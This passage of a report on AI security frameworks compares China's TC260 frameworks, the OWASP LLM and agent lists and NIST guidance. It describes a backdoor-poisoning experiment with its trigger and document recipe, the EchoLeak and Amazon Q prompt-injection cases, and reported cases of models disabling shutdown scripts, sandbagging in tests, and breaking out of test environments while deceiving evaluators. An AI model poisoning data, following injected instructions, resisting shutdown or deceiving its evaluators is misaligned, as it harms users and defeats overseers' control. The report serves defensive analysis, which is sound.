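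Chinese commentators put more emphasis on human control of AI. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said on the CAC's website that the core aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, stressed a new principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer discuss this change, but after covering open-source models and effects on jobs. They expect political control of content to remain the main motive for binding rules.

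These readings are compatible because the preface explains what prompted the revision, while Wang and Hong describe what they consider its most important result. Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's site, so it is good evidence of how the regulator wanted people to understand the edition, but weaker evidence of what officials will enforce. Sheehan and Singer's emphasis on open models is more useful to developers because it points to a technical problem many companies already have.

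### The poisoning experiment of October 2025

Less than a month after the release, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on data poisoning. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the training data, so poisoning a larger model, which trains on more text, would take more documents.

The team trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The smallest model therefore received about 12 billion tokens and the largest about 260 billion. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the normal amount of text. The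 team ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. These documents were meant to train the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

To measure the effect, the team gave the models 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what they wrote next:

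perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of the i-th one. The perplexity would be 2 if every token had a probability of 1/2, and 1,000 if every token had a probability of 1/1,000. Random tokens are improbable, so a successful attack raises perplexity a lot when the trigger is present and hardly changes it when the trigger is absent.

The attack worked reliably at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's normal training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text did not protect the largest model, so the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

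The team found a similar pattern in smaller fine-tuning tests, including some in which the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. But the main experiment only made models produce gibberish, which is fairly harmless and easy to notice. It did not show that 250 documents could make a model write insecure code or leak secrets, or that the number stays the same for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them past a developer's collection and filtering.

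### What 250 documents mean for checking data sources

In its draft guide, TC260 tells developers to inspect their data sources to prevent poisoning, and to manage those sources and trace data back to them. The experiment suggests that such checks are worthwhile but need to be stricter than checks for unlawful content.

A random sample can reveal a lot about unlawful content, because a source with a serious problem will usually have many bad documents, but it can easily miss a poisoning attack, which may involve very few. If the largest model's training documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 260 million of them. If 250 of those were poisoned, an inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one.

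Limiting how much text comes from any one source would not help much either, because a 1% limit would still allow 2.6 million documents from one website. It would be more useful to check who can publish on the site. A well-known site where anyone can post may be riskier than an obscure archive with careful editors, even if both have complete legal paperwork.

A simple content filter would probably catch long runs of random tokens, but well-written text with a subtler purpose would be harder to detect. If someone later discovers a backdoor, the developer can use records of where each document came from to remove everything from the suspect source and train a clean model.

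Publishers of open models often release the weights without the training data, so companies that build on these models cannot inspect that data. They have to trust the publisher or test the model's behaviour, and their tests may never include the trigger. TC260's two concerns, poisoned data and flaws that spread from open models, can therefore be the same problem at different stages.

### The draft guide of January 2026

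TC260 wrote the draft guide with banks, government data centres and companies including Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. It covers AI applications in every industry and turns the categories of Framework 2.0 into steps. During planning, an organisation identifies its risks under the three classes and then assigns the application one of the five grades.

Each party that will build or run the system then receives a rating for the maturity of its AI security, which must be at least as high as the application's grade. If the shop's assistant has grade three, for example, a developer rated four can work on it, but a hosting company rated two has to improve or the shop has to replace it.

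The guide's later steps address specific attacks. Before deployment, organisations should test how robust important decisions are to perturbed inputs and search for backdoors. At deployment, they should block prompt injection, which the guide mentions by name, check hardware and third-party tools for known exploitable flaws, and guard against backdoors planted by suppliers. Such flaws and supplier backdoors are supply-chain risks in the sense of component compromise, which Framework 1.0 had put under other headings.

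To prevent weight theft, the guide says an organisation retiring a system should dispose of the model files and weights so that nobody can restore or load them. While the system is running, the guide recommends access controls and, in some settings, encrypted data or isolated computing. Being able to return to an earlier version would help against tampering.

Organisations should repeat the security tests every year and whenever monitoring shows a small change in risk. After a serious incident or a major change in use, they should test whether the original safeguards still work and, if not, return to planning. A system that narrowly fails its tests before deployment can be tuned further, while one that fails badly goes back to design.

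The draft sets no general pass mark for these tests and leaves many details to other standards, some of which did not yet have a number. It specifies when a company should look for a hidden backdoor, which Framework 1.0 had not done, but gives no method for finding one.

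## A list for AI agents and a ranking checked against incidents, December 2025 to August 2026

OWASP published a separate list for agents a month before TC260's draft guide came out. Its lists for language models had dealt with agents mainly under excessive agency. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced the new list on 9 December and said that agents now needed closer attention. Hundreds of people contributed to the list, and the expert reviewers included Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST AI 100-2.

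| Entry | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden or misleading text makes the agent work towards an attacker's goal |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked passwords or excessive permissions let the agent act far outside its job |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool or another agent that it connects to while running contains a malicious change |
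| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes and runs code that gives an attacker control of a computer |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Someone plants false information in the agent's memory, which distorts later decisions |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept messages without checking who sent them or whether anyone changed them |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents and grows |
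| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent departs from its task and pursues other goals, sometimes secretly |

Some of these are familiar problems with worse consequences. Goal hijack, for example, is largely prompt injection against a system that can act. Memory poisoning is more specific to agents. An agent's memory consists of notes that the software feeds back to the model in later tasks. If a customer tells the online shop's agent that returns now go to a different address, and the agent saves this as a fact, it may send other customers' parcels there for weeks. The shop has to find and delete the note. Retraining the model would not help, because its weights haven't changed.

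Cascading failures can happen without an attacker. If 20 agents work in sequence, each gets its part right 99% of the time and none checks the others, then about 18% of tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰) will contain an error.

Auth0, which sells login software, describes rogue agents as compromised agents, which suggests an intruder. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also include agents that act on their own. Their example is the coding agent from the software company Replit, which deleted a customer's live database with no intruder involved.

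### EchoLeak and Amazon Q

Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. Security researchers showed that an attacker could send the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the software could retrieve the email along with other material, and the instructions could make the model send private data to the attacker. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide by the security vendor Cycode, calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to click on anything.

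Copilot already had permission to read the data, so the attacker did not need to steal a password. Training employees to avoid suspicious links would not have helped. A company could have reduced the damage by blocking the assistant from reading outside email while it handles confidential files, though that would make the assistant less useful.

The example for tool misuse is Amazon Q, a coding assistant. An attacker got instructions into a published version that told it to delete files and cloud resources. The attacker did not have to add a dangerous tool, because coding assistants can often run commands as part of their normal work. But the case fits the supply-chain entry just as well, because the instructions arrived with the product. Cycode reports more than 950,000 installations of the assistant, which is an upper limit on the number of possible targets rather than a count of victims.

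### The 2026 list for language models

OWASP's third list for language models followed on 3 August 2026, according to OWASP, although Infosecurity Magazine gives 4 August. On 12 August, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, according to Eric (2026) in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, an article on the Taiwanese technology site iT 邦幫忙.

| 2026 entry | Place in 2025 list | What it covers or adds |
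|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | 1 | Adds instructions hidden in images, audio or video, and instructions that stay in an agent's memory |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Covers personal data, trade secrets and passwords |
| LLM03 Excessive agency | 6 | Refers readers to the agent list when the model acts on its own |
| LLM04 Supply chain | 3 | Includes model files and add-ons that a company trusts without checking |
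| LLM05 Data and model poisoning | 4 | Adds malicious fine-tuning |
| LLM06 Unbounded consumption | 10 | Concentrates on requests that cost the attacker little and the operator a lot |
| LLM07 Misinformation | 9 | Adds wrong answers that cause other software to act |
| LLM08 Hidden context exposure | 7 | Replaces system prompt leakage |
| LLM09 Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Has the same scope as before |
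| LLM10 Improper output handling | 5 | Adds control codes that a terminal obeys and links that software opens automatically |

Unbounded consumption rose four places and excessive agency rose three, though Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list. Improper output handling fell five places even though its scope grew. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that it fell because the entries above it had become more urgent. Its lower place is therefore not a reason for developers to stop checking a model's output.

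Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, criticised the rise of excessive agency in the same article. He argued that a system needs more agency to find and repair its own flaws, and that restricting it would make it less capable and less secure. But OWASP's entry concerns agency beyond what the task requires. An agent that repairs a shop's website needs permission to change code, but it doesn't need access to customers' payments. Maccherone's objection is stronger when nobody can predict what a repair will require. He also warned that companies will respond to the list by adding approval steps, although an agent behaves a little differently each time it runs and nobody can approve its behaviour in advance.

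OWASP also acknowledged that its ten entries are different kinds of thing. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges them in rings. The outer ring contains ways into a system, such as a supply-chain attack. Four entries in the middle ring make an attack worse: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling. The centre contains three kinds of harm. Attacks usually move inwards and defences work outwards, so Eric advises companies to start with the harm they can least tolerate.

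The four middle entries can belong to more than one ring. For example, excessive agency usually only makes an attack worse, but an attack may begin with a malicious tool that an agent has already called.

### From system prompts to hidden context

The 2025 entry covered only the system prompt, but an application may give the model much more context that the user does not see. According to an article SC Media produced with OWASP, this hidden context also includes developers' instructions, policy information and tool schemas, which describe the functions a model can call and the information each one needs.

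In the shop, a schema might describe a refund function with three fields: the order number, the amount and the name of the employee who approved it. A customer who gets the assistant to reveal the schema learns that an approval field exists and can try to persuade the model to fill it in. The leak makes the next attack easier to design, though it does not move any money by itself. Invicti reports that OWASP treats exposure as amplifying other risks, with severity ranging from informative to critical.

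OWASP gives the same advice as for system prompts, which is to keep secrets out and enforce permissions elsewhere. If the shop's payment software checks the approval against its own records, it will reject a made-up name.

### How OWASP combined votes with incidents

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers sorted the 6,639 records, about 86%, that contained enough detail. Steve Wilson, who started the project, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

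The vote still counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Project leaders did not want one unusual year to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but they considered a quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident record differed widely.

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, one of the widest gaps between the two rankings. The weights may or may not keep such an entry in first place, depending on what OWASP multiplies by them.

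If the weights applied to positions, prompt injection would not have come first. It was first in the vote and could have been no higher than eleventh in the incident record, so its weighted average position would be 3.5 at best (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure came second, and Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on it. If it was second in both, its weighted average would be 2, ahead of prompt injection.

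Scores can give a different result because they preserve the size of a lead. These invented scores out of 100 show how:

| Entry | Vote | Incidents | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 10 | 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 10 = 73.75 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 75 | 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 75 = 71.25 |

Prompt injection stays first in the table despite its very low incident score. An entry stays ahead if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incident record. Prompt injection trails disclosure by 65 points in the incident record, so it needs a vote lead of about 22 points and has 25. If disclosure had received 75 points in the vote, it would have scored 75 overall and come first. The actual result therefore suggests either that prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin or that OWASP used some judgement beyond a simple average.

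Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom among practitioners but near the top in the incident record, and it moved up from ninth to seventh. Invicti thinks many teams still picture a person reading a wrong answer, although an agent may now act on it. For instance, a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent flaw could waste three hours of an engineer's time.

### Do defences explain the missing incidents?

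OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to companies' efforts to stop it. These efforts make successful attacks rarer, so fewer reach a public database, and the count understates the risk. Invicti goes further and says the low numbers mean the defences are working.

The count cannot show this by itself, because it depends on at least three things:

records = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone publishes

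If attackers made 100,000 attempts, 1% succeeded and companies published one success in ten, the databases would contain 100 records. Defences that cut the success rate to 0.1% would reduce this to 10, but so would a drop to 10,000 attempts or to publication of one success in a hundred. OWASP's explanation therefore requires evidence that the success rate fell.

Some evidence points against a large fall. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2025 that attacks adapted to a defence usually got past it. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June 2026. Wilson said that contributors had once thought it was similar to SQL injection, which careful programmers can largely avoid, but that they had been wrong. Wilson also thinks attackers are improving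 faster than models are learning to detect them.

A weaker version of OWASP's explanation still holds despite these objections. Companies may fail to stop the injection but limit what the model can do afterwards. An assistant that follows instructions in a malicious review but has no access to payments or private files will do little harm, and probably nobody will report it. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login and access software, made a similar point to ReversingLabs, saying that a breach amounts to only a log entry if the agent can reach one record instead of a whole database.

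Sensitive information disclosure ranks high in both the vote and the incident record, even though companies spend a lot on protecting confidential data. Strong defences evidently don't always keep a risk out of the databases. Leaks may be easier to notice, and in many places the law requires companies to report them.

The way incidents are classified could also explain part of the difference. EchoLeak began with prompt injection and ended with a data leak. If a classifier labels each record only by its outcome, it would count this case as disclosure and understate how often injection occurs.

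Prompt injection still deserves a high place because it affects any application that reads untrusted text, and many defences perform poorly in tests against adaptive attackers. The low count is a weaker reason, since either strong defences or poor reporting could explain it. Providers could test OWASP's explanation by publishing how many injection attempts they detect, how many get past the model and how many of those cause harm.

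### What public incident records miss

A vulnerability database mainly records flaws in products that many organisations use. A weakness that a researcher finds in a popular software library will probably get an entry, but if the shop finds one in its own assistant, it will fix it without telling anyone. The records are therefore more informative about shared components than about applications that companies build for themselves.

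An entry also does not mean that an attacker used the flaw. Researchers may report a flaw before any attacker finds it, and the database will list it the same way as one that has already caused losses. Some of OWASP's 7,714 "incidents" may therefore be flaws that no attacker has used.

Records of AI harms probably have a different bias. People notice a chatbot's false answer and journalists can write about it, whereas someone whose document was stolen may never learn that an assistant leaked it. That would raise the count for misinformation relative to secret attacks, so misinformation's high rank in these records isn't conclusive either.

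Counting records also gives a minor fault the same weight as a disaster, unless the count is adjusted for severity. The 1,075 records that OWASP could not classify could change the ranking, since the other 6,639 would average about 664 for each of ten entries. If these vague reports came disproportionately from one kind of attack, such as one whose victims prefer to say little, adding them could move that entry considerably.

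These problems support OWASP's decision to give the data only a quarter of the weight. But the vote is biased too, since practitioners are likely to worry about risks they hear about often, and vendors talk about prompt injection a lot. The incident data at least exposed one risk, misinformation, that practitioners may have neglected.

### Expensive requests and copied models

Unbounded consumption rose to sixth place partly because a request to an agent can now set off far more work than a request to a chatbot. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request may lead to dozens or hundreds of operations, including calls to other services and retries of failed steps. At 200 operations per request, a user limited to ten requests a minute can still cause 2,000 operations a minute. Besides limits on spending and steps, Cohen recommends an automatic cut-off for abnormal use.

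The same entry, LLM06, still covers model extraction through mass querying, which Infosecurity Magazine calls model cloning. OWASP still advises limiting how many requests a single source can make.

A rival can get around a per-account quota by opening many accounts. If the limit is 1,000 requests a day, a rival with 5,000 accounts can collect five million answers a day. The provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together, for example from shared payment details or similar patterns of questions. That may be difficult when a legitimate customer also sends millions of requests. A spending cap works against an attacker who wants to run up a victim's bill, but it helps even less than a quota here because a rival may be willing to pay for the answers.

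### NIST's work on agents in 2026

NIST's March 2025 edition of AI 100-2 gave agents about half a page. On 9 November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues released a draft successor under a new number, SP 2400-102 E2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft builds on the AI 100-2 series. Its five authors all worked on the 2025 edition and are now at NIST, Northeastern University, the UK AI Security Institute and the voice-technology company ElevenLabs. The 2025 edition remains NIST's latest final version.

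According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to limit them. It keeps an index of attacks and adds a second one for attacks on agents, so people will be able to refer to these attacks by identifier. Entries may still change after the comment period.

The draft uses "SI", short for super intelligence, where the earlier editions used "AI". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an SI agent as a system that receives information and acts on its own towards a specified goal. Such an agent typically consists of a generative model and software that gives the model tools. Many ordinary agents fit that description, so the new term does not mean that NIST has restricted its subject to machines far more intelligent than people.

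NIST has also begun a series on agent identity, covering how software can verify which agent is making a request and what that agent is allowed to do. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened the series in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October. The subject corresponds most closely to ASI03, identity and privilege abuse. In the shop, a refund agent with its own account could have narrower permissions than the employee who started it, and the shop could cancel that account without locking the employee out.

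The joint guidance of October 2026 addresses agents that misbehave without an attacker. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare staff and the organisation to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors |
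| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit the activity and shut it down |
| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Instructions from an attacker count as instructions, so a malicious review that makes the shop's agent pay a false refund is an attack, not a control incident. It would be a control incident if the agent switched off the refund limit by itself because the limit prevented it from finishing a task.

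OWASP's agent list covers both cases, the first under goal hijack and the second under rogue agents. NIST AI 100-2 covers only the first because it excludes failures without an adversary. An operator may not know at first which kind of case it has, since a hidden instruction can make an agent appear to act on its own. Keeping evidence matters because nobody can rule out an injection without a record of everything the agent read.

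More reporting would also help fill the gaps in OWASP's data. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing such incidents, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area for future work. The October practices ask companies to notify the government and share information publicly, but companies can decline to do either.

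## China's third framework, September 2026

TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, six weeks after OWASP's third list for language models came out. The launch took place in Jinan, in eastern China, at the opening of that year's Cybersecurity Week, according to China Daily. TC260 kept its three classes of risk and now lists 17 inherent risks in four groups:

| Group | Risk | What can go wrong | Does it take an attacker? |
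|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hallucination | The model invents facts or departs from the material in its prompt | No |
| | Unreliable safety mechanisms | The model has not properly learned its safety rules, or someone removes its safeguards | Not always |
| | Injection attacks | Someone misleads the model with crafted inputs or instructions, alters its weights or plants a backdoor | Yes |
| | Unintended behaviour | The model breaks rules, takes permissions nobody gave it or deceives its testers | No |
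| Algorithm | Poor explainability | Nobody can trace how the model reached an output | No |
| | Bias and discrimination | Designers' preferences or poor data lead to unfair decisions | No |
| | Weak robustness | Changing conditions or hostile interference cause errors | Not always |
| Data | Improper training content | False or biased material distorts the model's values and answers | No |
| | Unclear training sources | The developer has no record of where the data came from, or has not made sure that the sources were lawful | No |
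| | Poor annotation | Incomplete rules, unskilled staff or mistakes produce wrong labels | No |
| | Data poisoning | Someone tampers with training data or with sources the model consults in use | Yes |
| | Improper data processing | The company collects data unlawfully, or the model leaks it | Not always |
| | False personal information | The model gives wrong or incomplete details about a person | No |
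| | Synthetic data defects | AI-generated training data lose rare cases, amplify errors or reveal the original data | Not always |
| Computing facilities and operating environment | Computing security | Flaws in chips, scheduling software or networks lead to theft, tampering or interrupted work | Not always |
| | Component security | Software, plugins or interfaces contain flaws or backdoors, or someone sets them up badly | Not always |
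| | Supply chain | Another country cuts off chips, software, tools or services | No hacker, but a foreign government |

Framework 1.0 listed 13 inherent risks. It had no separate items for five subjects on the current list: safety mechanisms, unintended behaviour, unclear sources, false personal information and synthetic data. TC260 has also separated poisoning from improper training content, so a company can no longer address both by removing banned material. The total rose by only four because TC260 merged other items, moving model tampering into adversarial attacks and data leaks into unlawful collection.

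### Four kinds of attack in one item

The item on injection attacks covers crafting adversarial examples, inserting malicious instructions into the input, altering the model's weights, and planting backdoors. Engineers outside China usually use "injection" only for inserting malicious instructions, so when a Chinese company reports an "injection attack", they can't tell which of the four took place.

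The techniques require different kinds of access. Any customer of the online shop can post a review containing instructions, but only someone who can write to the shop's model storage can swap in altered weights. Each technique also needs its own defense, such as screening reviews for the first and checking the model file's fingerprint for the second. A buyer who hears that a product has passed its injection tests should therefore ask which techniques the testers tried.

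TC260 describes the harm from malicious instructions rather narrowly, as getting a model past its guardrails so that it produces illegal information. That description fits a user who talks a chatbot into writing banned content, but not the malicious review very well, because there the assistant only has to add an ordinary-looking link to a fake payment page. The Chinese sentence is ambiguous about whether the same harm applies to adversarial examples, which often just cause a wrong label. A tester who looked only for forbidden text would miss both the link and the wrong label.

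Still, the wording improves on Framework 2.0, because developers who read it will at least learn that readable text can carry an attack.

Adversarial examples can also fall under weak robustness, which includes malicious interference, and under a separate application risk if they mislead a robot's sensors. A company that wants to count these attacks will have to look under all three.

### Poisoning after training

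Framework 2.0 defined poisoning by its effect on a model's probability distribution. In the third edition, TC260 also includes tampering with knowledge bases, document stores, web sources and an agent's memory while the system is in use. These attacks change what the model reads and leave its weights alone, so the repair depends on what the attacker changed:

| What the attacker changes | Where the false information ends up | How to remove it |
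|---|---|---|
| Training data | In the weights | Remove the data and retrain, or return to a clean earlier version |
| Knowledge base or document store | In the prompt, whenever a question retrieves the passage | Delete the passage |
| Web page | In the prompt, whenever the model reads the page | Block the page, since only its owner can correct it |
| Agent's memory | In the prompt for later tasks | Delete the note and check what the agent has done since saving it |

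Retraining is expensive and would not fix the last three. Deleting a passage from a document store takes a minute, but it won't help if an agent has already copied the false statement into its memory. Web pages can also change after a company has approved them.

The broader definition makes "poisoning" overlap with "injection". If a review in the shop's retrieval store falsely states that refunds require a payment, that is poisoning. If the review instructs the assistant to demand the payment, it is both poisoning and injection. A test for one may not catch the other.

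### Stolen weights, hijacked training and faulty components

The computing item covers chips, the platforms that schedule computing work, and the networks that connect computing centres. TC260 warns that flaws or backdoors in this infrastructure can let someone tamper with a model, steal its weights, hijack a training job or interrupt a calculation. Attackers may also use up computing resources, and a problem in one provider's machines may spread to another's.

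A single weakness in the training system can lead to several of these harms. A developer submits a job that specifies a program, the location of the training data and the number of chips. Scheduling software then starts the program on suitable machines, which periodically save a copy of the unfinished model in case something fails. An intruder who controls this software can copy the saved model, point the job to poisoned data, replace the program or run other work on the chips. The developer may notice within minutes if a job stops, but is much less likely to notice one that finishes on time after training on the wrong data.

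ShadowRay, the campaign against the Ray software, fits this item well. In Framework 1.0, it would have taken two items, the one on infrastructure and the one on stealing and tampering, to cover what the attackers could have done.

The item covers weight theft only when it results from flawed infrastructure, so it may not cover an employee who sells the files or a thief who uses a stolen password. None of the 17 items mentions model extraction, although Framework 1.0 covered the theft of a model's "functions". A developer using the new list as a checklist should add a test of how much of the model an outsider can copy through queries.

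A separate item on component security covers development frameworks, execution platforms, software libraries, communication protocols, and the skills, plugins and service interfaces that agents call. TC260 includes poor configuration alongside defects, vulnerabilities and backdoors, which largely settles how to classify the dispute over Ray's missing login. The case belongs under component security whether Ray's software was flawed, as its critics said, or its users had set it up badly, as Anyscale said.

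The supply-chain item still covers only the risk of supplies being cut off, and the framework puts malicious code under component security. A foreign supplier that asks a Chinese customer about "supply chain risk" may therefore get an answer about access to chips when it wanted to know about malicious code.

### False answers and artificial training data

TC260 says models hallucinate because they learn statistical patterns from limited data and apply them to a much more complicated world, so their judgements can't be completely reliable. The item also includes answers that depart from the context the model has received. For example, the shop's software might correctly retrieve a policy that allows returns within 30 days, but the assistant might still tell a customer 60.

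False statements about people have their own item in the data group. Its wording closely follows Article 8 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, which requires organisations to ensure the quality of the personal information they handle. A hallucination about a person, such as a false claim to an employer that an applicant has a criminal record, may therefore put the assistant's operator in breach of that law.

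The synthetic data item covers model-generated training data, which developers use when real examples are scarce or private. TC260 warns that mixing it into training sets over several rounds can make a model lose information about rare cases, repeat old errors and eventually perform worse.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 customer complaints, and one of them reports a battery that caught fire. A model trained on these writes 1,000 artificial complaints, which become the only training data for the next model. Even if the model produces every kind of complaint at the right rate, the chance that none of the new ones mentions a fire is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Later models can't recover a case that has disappeared from their data. After five rounds, the chance that fires have disappeared rises to about 73%. The shop can prevent this by adding the original complaints to the training data each time.

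Synthetic data may also fail to protect privacy. If a synthetic complaint repeats a real customer's unusual story, someone may be able to identify the customer.

### Safety mechanisms in closed and open models

A model's safety mechanisms include its training to refuse harmful requests and the filters around it. TC260 says these mechanisms can fail because the model did not absorb its safety rules in training. It also lists separate weaknesses for closed and open models.

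The company behind a closed model designs its safeguards alone. Outsiders cannot easily audit them, and customers cannot adjust them. The safeguards may also handle context poorly. For example, a hospital pharmacist and a would-be poisoner might ask the same question about a lethal dose, and a model that cannot tell them apart will either refuse the pharmacist or help the poisoner.

Anyone can study an open model's safeguards and change or remove them. The publisher cannot fix every copy at once, and people who wanted the refusals gone will not install a fix. The company behind a closed model can change it on its own servers and protect every customer the same day.

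China has a commercial interest in this comparison because many of its companies publish their models' weights. Chinese developers have promoted open models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and use them for defence, according to a photo caption in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260's criticisms of closed models support that argument. But TC260 also gives the weaknesses of open models, and these are harder to fix because the publisher no longer controls the copies.

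The new edition also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models, according to *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a copy of the state television interview with Wen Yuheng on the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网. The interviewer called these prohibitions "red lines". Because the framework is voluntary, a regulator would need another rule to punish a company that crosses one.

### Models that break rules without an attacker

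The fourth model item covers behaviour that departs from what people intended. A model pursuing a task may break rules, obtain system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security measures. TC260 adds that a model may deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box in the text describes three kinds of reported case, without naming the models:

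- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue the task.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable evaluation.
- Some exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real outside systems.

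An incident from July 2026 closely resembles the last kind. 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), an article from a local Chinese broadcaster, reports that a United Nations scientific panel on AI reviewed the incident in a brief that September. During a cybersecurity exercise at OpenAI, an agent got around its restrictions and broke into another company's system. It also deceived evaluators and tried to hide its cheating. TC260 may have had this incident in mind, since it was public two months before the framework came out.

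Deceiving evaluators is especially awkward because most other safety measures depend on tests. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, testers will see violations in only 1% of cases. Running more tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 10%. Testers need either records from actual use or tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work.

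TC260 grades a system's risk partly by how intelligent the system is, so a model that hides its abilities by performing badly on purpose might get a lower grade and face weaker safeguards.

TC260 lists this behaviour under inherent risks and the possibility of AI escaping human control altogether under derivative risks. A model that disables one shutdown script has a technical fault that its developer can investigate. Losing control of AI in general would be a problem for society, even if it began with many such faults.

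### Four risks of agents

Agents have their own group among the application risks. TC260 divides it into four items:

| Risk | Problems TC260 lists | What could happen at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | Stolen credentials, impersonation, excessive authorisation | The refund agent can also change suppliers' bank details |
| Reasoning and planning | Misunderstood intentions, departures from the planned route, hijacked goals | Told to reduce complaints, the agent deletes them |
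| Tool calls | Hijacked or poisoned tools, contaminated responses, overload | A courier's tracking service returns a false delivery address |
| Memory | Improper retention, distortion, contamination, theft | The agent keeps a customer's card number and later reveals it |

TC260 attributes reasoning and planning problems to the limits of an agent's design and changes in its surroundings, as well as to outside interference, so they can occur without an attacker. An agent may also distort its own memory. For example, a customer might ask for a refund only if a parcel fails to arrive by Friday. If the agent saves this as "customer wants a refund", it may later refund a parcel that arrived on Wednesday.

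The tool problems differ in where the attacker intervenes. Security engineers usually use "tool poisoning" to mean hiding instructions in a tool's description, which an agent reads to decide when and how to use the tool. In hijacking, the attacker takes over the tool or redirects the call. A contaminated response can come from a tool that works correctly but passes on false data, so checking the tool's code wouldn't reveal the problem.

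One attack can involve all four items. Suppose a fraudster plants a note in the courier's tracking data saying that returns now go to a new address. The shop's agent reads the note through its tracking tool and changes its plan. It saves the address in memory, then uses permissions it should never have had to redirect parcels already on their way. The shop could have prevented most of the loss at any of these points. Removing the permissions would probably be the easiest, because it works even if nobody notices the note.

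TC260 probably treats these as application risks because they depend on how people deploy a model. Whoever builds an agent decides which tools, permissions and memory the model gets. One company might use a model only to answer questions while another lets the same model make payments, and much of the added risk comes from the second company's choices.

Some risks don't fit neatly into either the inherent or the application category. TC260 describes application risks as misuse and abuse, but an agent can misunderstand an ordinary request from a careful user. A malicious plugin fits both the inherent risk of faulty components and the application risk of poisoned tools. If an agent takes permissions without authorisation, the cause could be the model's behaviour, which is an inherent risk, or an operator who gave it too much access, which is an application risk. Investigators may need the agent's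 full records to determine which. A company that reviewed only the 17 inherent risks would miss much of what can go wrong with its agents.

### Robots and cyberattacks

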